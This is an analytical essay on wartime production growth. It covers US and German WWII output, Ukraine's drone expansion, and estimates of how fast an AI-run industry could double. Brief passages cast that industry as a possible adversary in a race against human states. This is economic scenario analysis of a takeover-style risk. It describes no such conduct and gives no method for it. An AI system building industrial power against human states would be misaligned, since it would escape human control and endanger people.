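In October General Brehon Somervell, the army's chief supply officer, urged the board to reject and suppress the economists' findings. The board accepted the findings, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. Aircraft output fell short of Roosevelt's targets by 20 per cent in 1942 and 31 per cent in 1943.

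Kuznets and Nathan had been too pessimistic before. In 1940 Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft, which both economists thought was beyond the country's capacity, by Ilzetzki's account. The country built nearly twice that many in 1944 alone. Perhaps the output of a single product is harder to judge than total output, because planners can take resources from the rest of the economy to make more of one product but can't do that for every product at once.

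### The surge ceiling

A rough formula shows how far redirection can go. If military spending rises from a share *s*₀ of national output to a share *s*₁, and the whole economy grows by a factor *g*, then military spending grows by a factor of

(*s*₁ / *s*₀) × *g*

Suppose military spending rises from 2 to 40 per cent of the economy while the economy grows 1.6-fold, as the American economy did between 1940 and 1944. Military spending then rises 32-fold. With the same economic growth, a country that goes from 20 to 40 per cent increases its military spending only 3.2-fold. Britain and Germany, which had rearmed earlier, were closer to this second case.

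Ilzetzki puts American government purchases, including civilian ones, at 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war and 44 per cent in 1945. If civilian purchases stayed at or below 9 per cent of GDP, the military share peaked at 35 per cent or more. Part of that military spending paid for soldiers' wages and food rather than weapons.

By 1943, the main shortage was shifting from factories and materials to labour, because the armed forces and the factories were recruiting from the same population. The government classified local labour markets by how short of workers they were and tried to steer contracts to places with more workers available. In 1944, shipbuilders found that shortages of engines, skilled workers and good managers limited them more than shortages of steel.

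Still, the United States probably never reached its limit, so its peak output is a minimum estimate of what the economy could have produced. Output flattened and fell in 1944 largely because the armed forces wanted less. Every quarterly aircraft schedule that year was lower than the one before, partly because combat losses had been smaller than expected. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also attribute the fall in steel, copper and aluminium production to cuts in orders.

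### Did Albert Speer work a miracle?

Germany had no such reason to cut back, so its record is a better guide to physical limits. The official index of arms production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, but the number of people making arms inside Germany grew by only about 30 per cent, so output per worker apparently more than doubled.

The traditional explanation is Speer's reforms. His ministry reduced the number of weapon types, discouraged design changes and made firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government also replaced cost-plus contracts, which paid a firm its costs plus a percentage, with fixed prices that let firms keep some of what they saved.

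*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) checked this account against the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. The aviation ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few aircraft types. Value added per manual worker grew by 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, but by about 3.5 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943. Three makers of the Ju 88 bomber took an average of 100,000 hours to build each aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office. After that, output grew mainly because the firms kept adding workers and equipment.

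The index itself made Speer's record look better than it was. His staff chose two weak months at the start of 1942 as its base. The index also included arms from occupied countries and counted repaired aircraft along with new ones.

Labour was probably the tightest constraint. Factories often lacked the workers to run a second or third shift, and the regime turned to forced labour. At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 per cent of manual workers by March 1944. Junkers, the largest of the seven firms, lost between a fifth and a third of its employees each year, yet its hours per aircraft kept falling. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, by improving how they organised production.

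Speer's influence may be hardest to find in aircraft production, because the aviation ministry controlled it until March 1944. Budrass and colleagues allow that other arms industries may have been different. Speer's side could also point to a real surge after a new staff with first claim on workers and materials took charge of fighter production that spring. Monthly aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July. But February had been a month of heavy bombing, and the increase again came from redirecting workers and materials. For the war as a whole, the case against a miracle is stronger. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) describes growth in the aircraft industry as "much more continuous" than the official index suggests, which agrees with Harrison's finding for German arms production as a whole.

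### Why the curve is S-shaped

These mechanisms account for the S-shaped curves that Harrison fitted to war production. Output rises slowly at first because new plants take a year or more to deliver much. It then climbs steeply as many plants open within a few months, just when learning is fastest. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found a second change in the growth of American munitions output in late 1943 or early 1944, when the climb gave way to a plateau. Falling orders contributed to the plateau, but growth would have slowed anyway because each worker could be moved from civilian to war production, or hired out of unemployment, only once. New factories could have raised the limit on output, but they needed workers, and by then few were left to hire.

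## How fast did Ukraine expand drone production?

Ukraine's drone industry is the closest recent counterpart to the wartime aircraft surge. By one official count, Ukrainian firms made 1,200 drones in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and 1.7 million in 2024. That is a 1,400-fold increase in two years, compared with a 263-fold increase in American heavy bomber output over four years.

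Most of the drones Ukraine builds are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft with several rotors that a pilot steers into a target using live video from an onboard camera. Ukraine also builds winged drones for long-range strikes and interceptors that bring down Russian attack drones, but in much smaller numbers, so any total for "drones" is mostly a count of FPVs.

### Output, orders and capacity

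The official count comes from a government ministry through the research group StateWatch. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025), the count leaves out drones that firms made to order for charities, army units and city councils. Those buyers mattered a lot early in the war, so the 2022 figure of 1,200 is certainly too low. Part of the jump in 2023 must reflect the state beginning to approve and buy drones that others had been paying for.

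The official count of Ukraine's drone production in 2023 is 415,030, but the Georgetown Security Studies Review estimates 600,000 small drones, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) estimates 800,000 drones of all types. Estimates for 2024 are closer together, from 1.7 to 2.2 million. For 2025, Euromaidan Press estimates at least 4 million.

The earliest figures for FPVs are purchases. The state's "Army of Drones" programme bought 500 in 2022 and about 100,000 in 2023, according to Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'* (2024). Output was rising steeply by the end of 2023. The minister for strategic industries expected more than 50,000 to be produced in December alone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine produced over 50,000 FPV drones in December* (2023).

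Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024) reported the defence minister's statement that Ukraine had manufactured over 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024. Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) reported that the armed forces received 3 million in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as the year before. That implies deliveries of about 1.2 million in 2024, some 300,000 fewer than the number manufactured. Dividing 2025 deliveries by 2024 production therefore gives a growth multiple of about 2 instead of almost 2.5.

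Deliveries lag behind orders. The defence ministry ordered 1.6 million drones of all types in 2024. Militarnyi's *In 2025, the Ukrainian Defense Forces started receiving about 200 thousand drones* reports that suppliers had delivered 1.28 million of them at the time of the count and that another 367,000 were due by the end of the year.

The ministry behind the official count thought Ukrainian firms could make 8 million drones in 2025, about twice what they made. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity for FPVs alone at more than 8 million a year. Mistaking capacity for output would make production appear to have grown almost fivefold in 2025, when it roughly doubled.

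| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones made, official count | 1,200 | 415,030 | 1.7m | – | – |
| Drones made, wider count | – | 800,000 | 2.2m | at least 4m | about 10m |
| FPVs bought or received by the state | 500 | about 100,000 | about 1.2m | 3m | – |
| FPVs made | – | – | over 1.5m | – | 8–9m |

The forecast of 10 million drones comes from President Zelensky. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July he gave this figure as the current annual rate, and that he wants to reach 20 million with foreign support. In January a deputy defence minister had spoken of 7 million. The FPV forecast is an unofficial November estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

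### The multiples fell, then stopped falling

The next table turns these figures into growth multiples, with doubling times in months in brackets.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones made, official count | 346 (1.4) | 4.1 (6) | – | – |
| Drones made, wider count | – | 2.8 (8) | 1.8 (14) | 2.5 (9) |
| FPVs bought or received by the state | 200 (1.6) | 12 (3) | 2.5 (9) | – |

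The twelvefold figure for growth in FPV drones is probably too high, because the 2023 number covers one purchasing programme and the 2024 number covers all the FPVs the armed forces received. Still, growth in each series slowed as output rose, much as it did for American tanks after 1941. By 2025 Ukraine's drone output was doubling about once a year, roughly the pace that researchers project for an AI-run industry.

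Growth seems to have picked up again in 2026, though the evidence is less clear than the headlines suggest. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports on a ministry statement about orders and deliveries rather than production. According to the text of the statement, published in Kompyuternoe Obozrenie's *З початку року Міноборони законтрактувала на 300% більше БпЛА* (2026), FPV deliveries rose to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of almost 270 per cent.

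The ministry did not say which period it was comparing with, but it was probably comparing deliveries with the same months of 2025. Its procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025, so 3.7 times the full-year total would be nearly 9 million by early October, when FPV orders for 2026 were only 54 per cent above the 2025 total. If ordering continued at the same pace, FPV orders would roughly double over the year. Firsov's estimate of output is 2.7 to 3 times the 3 million delivered in 2025. A multiple of 2 to 3 is therefore a reasonable guess for FPV growth in 2026.

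Growth looks much more ordinary when measured in money. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, puts the industry's sales at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales therefore took 14 to 16 months to double, even before adjusting for inflation. Price is an imperfect measure of industrial effort, but like aircraft weight, it corrects for differences between products that a unit count ignores. A workshop that switches from making a few large reconnaissance drones to making thousands of FPVs can multiply its unit count without a proportional increase in work.

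### Long-range drones and interceptors

The evidence on long-range drones concerns their use more than their production. In late 2023 the government expected to be able to make more than 1,000 drones with a 1,000-kilometre range in 2024, and more than 10,000 medium-range drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that Ukraine used six times as many long-range drones in 2025 as in 2024, equivalent to a doubling time of less than five months.

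In August 2026 Zelensky set a goal of 1,000 long-range drones a day, up from an average of 300. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats these as production figures, but Zelensky's words could equally refer to launches. In April an analyst had estimated that Ukraine was launching 237 a day. A rate of 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, or around 1 per cent of Ukraine's total drone output.

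Production of interceptor drones grew later and more abruptly. Ukraine made 100,000 in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026) reports more than 1,500 a day in December and January. At that rate, Ukraine would have made almost half of the year's total in December alone, and would make about 550,000 in a full year. The state's main channel, its procurement agency, supplied only some of these drones, almost 950 a day in December, according to Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Increased Contracting of Interceptor Drones* (2025).

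### Workshops, small firms and bought parts

Early in the war the army gave its drone units too little money, so volunteers raised funds from the public and people began assembling drones, often in makeshift workshops at home. OSW notes that scattered production is hard for Russia to bomb and lets makers tailor drones to particular units. But by 2025 it had also left Ukraine's drone forces flying a confusing variety of more than 250 models, which differed widely in quality.

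OSW counts 41 new aircraft makers in 2022, almost all of them drone companies, followed by 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. By January 2026, more than 160 firms were making FPV drones, from large factories to small specialists.

They could start so quickly because they bought almost all the parts for their drones. At the end of 2023, Zelensky described the work as assembly from ready-made parts, and Militarnyi's *Kamyshin* reports that most of the motors, microelectronics and cameras came from China. Factories around the world make those parts in vast numbers for other products. Denain and Rivière put camera output at 7 billion a year, so one camera for each of 10 million drones would take less than 0.2 per cent of the supply. Unlike American mobilisation, which had redirected a large share of the country's own industry, Ukraine's expansion used a small share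 of other countries' output. A small country that can import parts freely may therefore be able to raise production of some weapons much further than its own economy would suggest.

The government also made it easier to sell to the army. A pilot scheme simplified drone purchases from March 2023, and the government made it permanent in December 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in Espreso's *Production of a million FPV drones per year is 'quite real'* that Ukraine had also changed more than 20 laws and regulations, removed taxes on components and raised the profit margin it allowed manufacturers to 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in NATO countries. The American government had used generous contracts in much the same way.

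In December 2024 the government tried to reduce the variety of drones by requiring a certificate for each model. OSW found that this lengthened procurement and created openings for corruption. Six months later the defence ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades order directly from approved makers. Delivery took ten days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *$45 billion from partners, over 3 million strike drones, more Ukrainian weapons* (2025).

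A direct link between soldiers and makers matters because drones go out of date so fast. OSW cites an estimate that jamming defeated up to 75 per cent of the drones both sides used in 2024. One response was a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and cannot be jammed by radio. Design changes had helped delay Ford's Willow Run bomber plant for two years, but a workshop that assembles drones by hand can change designs more easily because it has few specialised tools to replace. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency reports that since March 2026 the ministry has had to base its drone requirements on battlefield data about which models work (NACP, 2026).

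Foreign governments paid for part of the expansion. They put $6.7 billion into Ukraine's arms industry in 2025, and more than 70 per cent of that assistance went to unmanned systems, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026).

### More factories than money

At the beginning of 2026, Ukraine said it could make more than 8 million FPVs a year, but its forces had received only 3 million in 2025. OSW cites an estimate that a typical brigade used several hundred FPVs a month and needed about 2,500. Unlike American aircraft makers in 1944, Ukrainian firms lacked money rather than demand.

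Spare capacity would explain why growth picked up in 2026 from a base of millions of drones. Factories were already partly idle, so more orders could raise output at once. Drone contracts for the first half of the year totaled 333.6 billion hryvnias (roughly $7.5 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The whole arms industry's projected capacity for 2026 was $55 billion.

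Such capacity figures deserve some suspicion because they come from officials who are asking allies for money and don't explain how they arrived at them. It is unclear whether all the factories could get enough parts and workers to run at full capacity at the same time, the same problem that Kuznets and Nathan raised about American plans in 1942. Powers reports that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine for 2026 was still unused in October, so a lack of promised money was not the only difficulty.

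### Chinese parts

Ukraine still relies on China for much of what goes into its drones, including, according to OSW, electric motors, lithium-ion batteries, carbon fibre, chips, antennas and cameras. About 90 per cent of the optical fibre available to drone makers is also Chinese. Officially, 96.2 per cent of the drones Ukraine used in 2024 were Ukrainian, but that figure counts drones that Ukrainian firms assembled from Chinese parts. It is also hard to reconcile with OSW's finding that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China that year. The official figure may leave out drones that volunteers bought.

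It is unclear how far Ukraine has replaced these parts. The security council wrote in January 2026 that the country had "managed to localize the production of components", but did not say which components or what share. That same month, Ukrainska Pravda's *Engineers, missile strikes and high technology* (2026) named component manufacturing as a possible source of growth in the year ahead, which suggests that much remained to be done. Motors wound in Ukraine still need permanent magnets, and China dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets and has restricted their export.

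In late May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine and the European Union. OSW found no such halt in Ukrainian and EU trade data. Many Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries, especially Poland. Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024, and the 2025 total had reached €422 million by July. OSW concludes that a Chinese ban aimed only at Ukraine would have little effect, and considers a ban on exports to everyone unlikely.

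Drone output roughly doubled in 2025, so any Chinese restrictions at most slowed growth. But Ukraine has never had to do without Chinese parts, so we can't tell from its record how many drones it would make without them. The closest test came in 2026, when the world price of optical fibre jumped. According to Kompyuternoe Obozrenie's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026), the government adjusted the prices in its contracts for fibre-optic drones and supplies continued. Paying more might not keep supplies coming under an embargo.

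### Why Epoch AI's multiple is so low

In their list of production shocks, Denain and Rivière estimate that the war in Ukraine raised the growth multiple of what they label world FPV drone production from 1.11 to only 1.32, a doubling time of 30 months. These figures can't be for FPVs alone, since Ukraine's purchases of them rose from 500 to millions within three years.

The disputed row probably covers all drones, including civilian ones. Elsewhere in the study, Denain and Rivière put world production of all drones at 16 million in 2025, with a doubling time of 33 months. That doubling time implies an annual growth multiple of 1.29, close to the row's 1.32.

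A steep rise in military drone production can be hard to see in world totals because the civilian industry is large. If world output grew by a factor of 1.29 a year, it rose from about 7.5 million drones in 2022 to about 16 million in 2025, an increase of about 8.5 million. Over the same period, Ukraine's annual output rose from very little to at least 4 million. Ukrainian military figures reported by RBC-Ukraine imply that Russia made about 4 million FPVs in 2025. If the world total fully counts both countries' drones, the two countries account for nearly all of the increase.

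The world multiple should also rise sharply in 2026. Ukraine expects to make about 6 million more drones than in 2025, and Russia reportedly planned 3 million more FPVs. Those increases alone would raise a world total of 16 million by more than half. Ukraine's figures are the better guide for forecasting how fast a country can multiply its output of a new weapon, while the world figure is more useful for judging how much an already large industry can grow.

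### Artillery shells

Artillery shell production was harder to expand than drone production. Denain and Rivière find that combined American and European shell output was flat before the war and then grew about 1.7-fold a year, doubling roughly every 16 months. Ukraine's drone output rose fivefold in two years, from 800,000 to 4 million, an increase that would take three years at the pace of shell production.

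A shell has far fewer parts than a drone and needs no camera or motor, but making one requires a forge to shape the steel body, a chemical plant to make the high explosive, and a specialised plant to fill the shell. These plants are expensive and dangerous to run, take years to build, and have few civilian equivalents for a government to convert. Ukraine used to import nearly all its artillery and mortar ammunition. In 2025 its defence ministry began offering grants of up to 150 million hryvnias per project to manufacturers in a few priority fields, including explosives.

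A weapon's complexity is therefore a poor guide to how fast its output can grow. FPV drones contain sophisticated electronics, but civilian factories already make those parts by the million, and assembling the drones takes little equipment. Although a shell is simple, several stages of its production depend on plants that only arms makers need.

Ukraine's security council describes FPV drones as a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition in 2023. Unable to get enough shells, Ukraine made large numbers of these drones, which could hit some of the same targets. OSW expects drones to complement conventional weapons and doubts that they will ever fully replace them.

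In a race against an AI-run industry, human states could probably do the same, first expanding production of weapons they could assemble from civilian parts. Starting from a base of millions, they might more than double their output of these weapons each year while new explosives plants were still being built. They could do this only if the countries that make the motors and batteries were willing and still able to supply them.

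## How fast could an industry run by AI double in size?

Ukraine multiplied its drone output largely by buying parts from factories in other countries. An AI-run industry that kept doubling would soon need more of everything than other producers could sell it, so it would have to expand its own mines, power stations and factories. Its doubling time would depend on how long a complete set of machines takes to produce another.

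Machines could make more machines quite quickly today if there were enough people to run them. Binder argues that building many more factories now would be pointless, because nobody would be free to work in them. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots and AI that could do every job would change this, because factories could then make the workforce for new factories.

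### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry in a country buys from every other. They show how much aluminium goes into aircraft and how much electricity goes into aluminium, so a planner can trace an order for bombers back to the power stations. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and by Binder's account he came within a couple of per cent. American war planners, worried about the Soviet Union, funded the work because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms. Kuznets and Nathan had struggled with a similar problem in 1942, using much cruder totals.

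The mathematician John von Neumann studied how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested its entire surplus in production. The fastest rate that such an economy can sustain indefinitely is now called the von Neumann growth rate. The economy reaches this rate only when its industries are the right sizes relative to one another.

An imaginary economy that makes only steel and machines shows why the sizes matter. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel or build 2 new machines, each containing 5 tonnes of steel. The economy starts with 100 machines, and new ones begin work at the end of the year.

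| Machines making steel | Machines building machines | Steel made, tonnes | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 400 | 80, because steel runs out |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 600 | 80, with steel left over |

An even split is best, and it doubles the number of machines in a year. Algebra gives the same answer without trial and error. Let *s* be the yearly output of steel, *m* the yearly output of machines and *g* the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, so *s* = 5*m*. Each tonne of yearly steel output ties up 0.1 of a machine, and each machine of yearly output ties up 0.5. To grow at rate *g*, the economy must add that fraction of its machines every year, so

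*m* = *g* × (0.1*s* + 0.5*m*)

Replacing *s* with 5*m* gives *m* = *g* × *m*, so *g* is 1, or 100 per cent a year.

If every machine needed an operator and the economy had only 100 people, the second hundred machines would stand idle and growth would stop after one year. If the economy could build a robot operator with a quarter of the steel and machine time needed for a machine, it would make 80 machines and 80 robots in the first year instead of 100 machines. Growth would then continue, but at 80 per cent a year instead of 100. If a fifth of the machines and robots wore out each year, growth would slow to 60 per cent, a doubling time of about 18 months.

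Real tables have hundreds of industries, but the calculation has the same form:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

In this equation, *x* lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, the table *A* gives what the industry uses up, *D* gives what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings it must have. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single highest growth rate, at which every industry grows in step, and a computer can find this rate.

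### Two rough estimates

In their 2025 Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two simpler ways. One treats all of American manufacturing as a single machine that makes machines. According to the note, manufacturers added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, so they would take 2.1 years to produce value equal to their capital. Both dollar figures should almost certainly be in trillions, because Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must own far more than a five-thousandth of that. The note's summary table also prints the formula upside down, as output divided by capital. Neither error affects the result, because the units cancel and the text correctly divides capital by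 output.

This calculation leaves out what new machines could produce before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months. It also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out every year, the doubling time would lengthen again to about 22 months, so two years is a fair estimate from the ratio.

Davidson and Hadshar use judgement to lower the doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less". Labour is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and the ratio leaves it out, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also suggest that highly capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This last adjustment accounts for most of the reduction, but no data on AI-managed factories support it.

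Their other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and was twice as productive per hour as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes that the factories already exist and that their owners spread the cost of the factories over about ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each new factory would have to repay its cost ten times as fast, and building it in a hurry would cost more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

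This method is weak because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which reflect a shortage of workers that the robots would end. A short payback time is good evidence that the first robots would be very profitable, but it doesn't establish how fast a large robot industry could double. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, and they conclude that the real-world doubling time would be a few years at first, rather than months or decades.

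The researcher Carl Shulman had already reasoned about robot doublings in 2023. *The AI Industrial Explosion* groups his argument with Davidson and Hadshar's, as arguments for far faster growth than most economists expect. These writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they read and advise one another. For example, Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting that they compare output with capital.

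### Binder's calculation with present-day methods

Part 1 applies von Neumann's method to 398 American industries. Binder combines the 2017 input-output tables with official data on each industry's equipment and buildings, how fast they wear out, and how many hours a week plants run. He keeps every production method as it is but replaces the workers. Each industry must buy computing for all the jobs it automates and robots for the physical ones. A robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. A $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers, based on a central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. That estimate could be about a hundred times too high or too low.

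Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, converted from the growth rates.

| Each row adds to the one above | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mines and energy need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
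| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would double in 9 to 14 months.

Construction lags slow growth because they tie up materials that could be used to expand production. In an economy that doubles every ten months, steel that sits in a half-built factory for two years could otherwise have helped produce more than four times as much capacity. Binder assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout the project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. A two-year lag for buildings would lengthen the doubling time from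 about 11 months to 17.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output, compared with 6 per cent today, while robots and data centres together would account for only about 2 per cent. This is why free labour and paid robot labour give such similar results. However, in Part 1 a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when plants run day and night, although Binder later wrote that even a rise of that size would not significantly change the growth rate.

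Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In a war, weapons would count as consumption too, so an AI that devoted half its output to arms would double its industry in closer to two years than one.

### How far to trust the calculation

Binder's tables measure output in dollars, although the question is about physical goods. Using prices is not a problem in itself, since measuring steel in dollars at any fixed price per tonne would leave the growth rate of the steel-and-machines economy unchanged. A bigger problem is that the tables average over products. An industry may make thousands of products, and a dollar of its output represents the typical mix, but an economy that was building itself might need more of whichever products are slowest and hardest to make. The data on capital are also less detailed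 than the tables' 398 industries, because the government reports capital stocks for only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives each industry the average for its group.

The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy. In effect, it assumes that American industry could make everything the country now imports, with no more equipment than comparable American industries use. That is plausible for steel and cement in a country this large, but less plausible for the most advanced chips.

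As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using tables with only 45 industries each. Apart from Britain and Ireland, whose data have known faults, the countries have doubling times ranging from 12 months for France to 21 for Germany, with the United States at 15. The result does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But all these countries use similar machinery and accounting, so the check cannot reveal an error that they share.

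The age of the 2017 tables probably matters little. In Part 3 of the series, Binder calculates that the American economy's free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947, falling by about 1 per cent a year. At that pace, the tables might overstate the present rate by a tenth.

The fall happened because most progress in manufacturing has saved labour by using more machinery. That made sense when workers were expensive, but it means each unit of output now requires more capital, which takes longer to reproduce.

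### Choosing methods to suit cheap labour

If labour became cheap, an AI would have no reason to keep methods that companies chose because labour was expensive. Part 3 estimates how much faster the economy could grow if the AI switched methods without using any new technology. Binder considers four changes.

The AI could leave out everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, since a mine without staff clearly needs no offices. If the AI made only this change and matched the shortest construction times that builders have achieved, the economy would double in a little over nine months.

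AI could also run every plant nearly as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the ninetieth percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that better management, information technology and training could close about a third of the gap, and that location, pricing and measurement error explain the rest. This raises growth only modestly, partly because some of the improvement would save labour, which would already be cheap.

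Equipment could be less durable. A machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all of its life in an economy many times larger than the one it was built in, so most of its durability would be wasted. Binder thinks a 10 per cent saving in capital is probably conservative, and also tests larger savings that vary by type of equipment. The larger figures are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them.

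Finally, industries could use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's model, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. How far an industry would shift towards labour depends on how easily it can substitute labour for machinery. Economists have measured this only for small changes in wages, so applying their results to a fall of 92 per cent is a long extrapolation.

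All four changes together bring the doubling time to about six months. Binder also tries a different version of the fourth change, using older methods from American industry. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less capital per tonne. For each of 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, Binder lets a computer choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this gives a doubling time of between four and five months.

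Binder's central range for the doubling time is four to eight months. The eight-month figure is fairly well supported, because it requires little more than removing human facilities and using a few old methods for making standard materials. The four-month figure depends on several uncertain gains happening together. Both figures assume full reinvestment, and Binder has not recalculated how resource depletion would affect the new mix of methods.

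### Would later doublings be faster?

The growth described so far has a fixed doubling time. If robots and factories became cheaper to make as their numbers grew, each doubling would take less time than the last. Forethought estimates from the learning curves of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled.

Suppose industry first doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. Industry would be 512 times its original size after five and a quarter years, compared with about 38 times if it kept doubling once a year. A few years of such growth could decide a war, although it would soon run into physical limits.

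The forecast depends heavily on the choice of learning curve. If costs halve in three doublings, they fall by about 20 per cent per doubling, the classic figure for wartime aircraft. But when Lafond and colleagues allowed for the effect of time, Army contract prices in their data fell by only 7 per cent per doubling. At that rate costs take almost ten doublings to halve, so if the first doublings took a year each, growth would accelerate little in the first five years. There is no trustworthy curve for robots themselves. One reader of the Forethought note argued that a superhuman AI would learn more from each unit and so follow a steeper curve. Davidson thought a single jump followed by the usual slope was more likely, but accepted that the steeper curve was possible.

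Construction lags also weaken the effect of lower costs. If capital can produce its own value in *r*⁻¹ years but takes *L* years to enter service, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

With *r* = 1 and a lag of six months, the doubling time is about 12 months. Halving the cost of capital raises *r* to 2, but the doubling time falls only to about seven months, not six, because a faster-growing economy loses more growth while it waits for each factory.

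### Physical limits

An economy cannot outgrow its energy supply. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, on cheap power, starts with the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If an energy system has to supply the energy for its own replacement and expansion, its growth rate can be no higher than one divided by the payback time.

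Binder estimates that the payback time for electricity generation with today's solar technology is about 1.6 years. A solar-powered economy could therefore double no faster than every 13 months, and the calculation for all industries together gives a doubling time of 17 months. Under the same assumptions, an economy that burned fossil fuels could double in about seven months.

Binder then asks how light a solar power system could be. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to keep it working for decades. The alternative is a thin plastic film that engineers would roll out on the ground and replace after a year, with iron-air batteries for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Adding the factories that make the system, and the time to build them, gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days.

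That figure is a limit for the power supply alone. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. Other industries would also slow growth. In the present-day model, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel become the constraint. Robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder finds it plausible that they would be harder to speed up.

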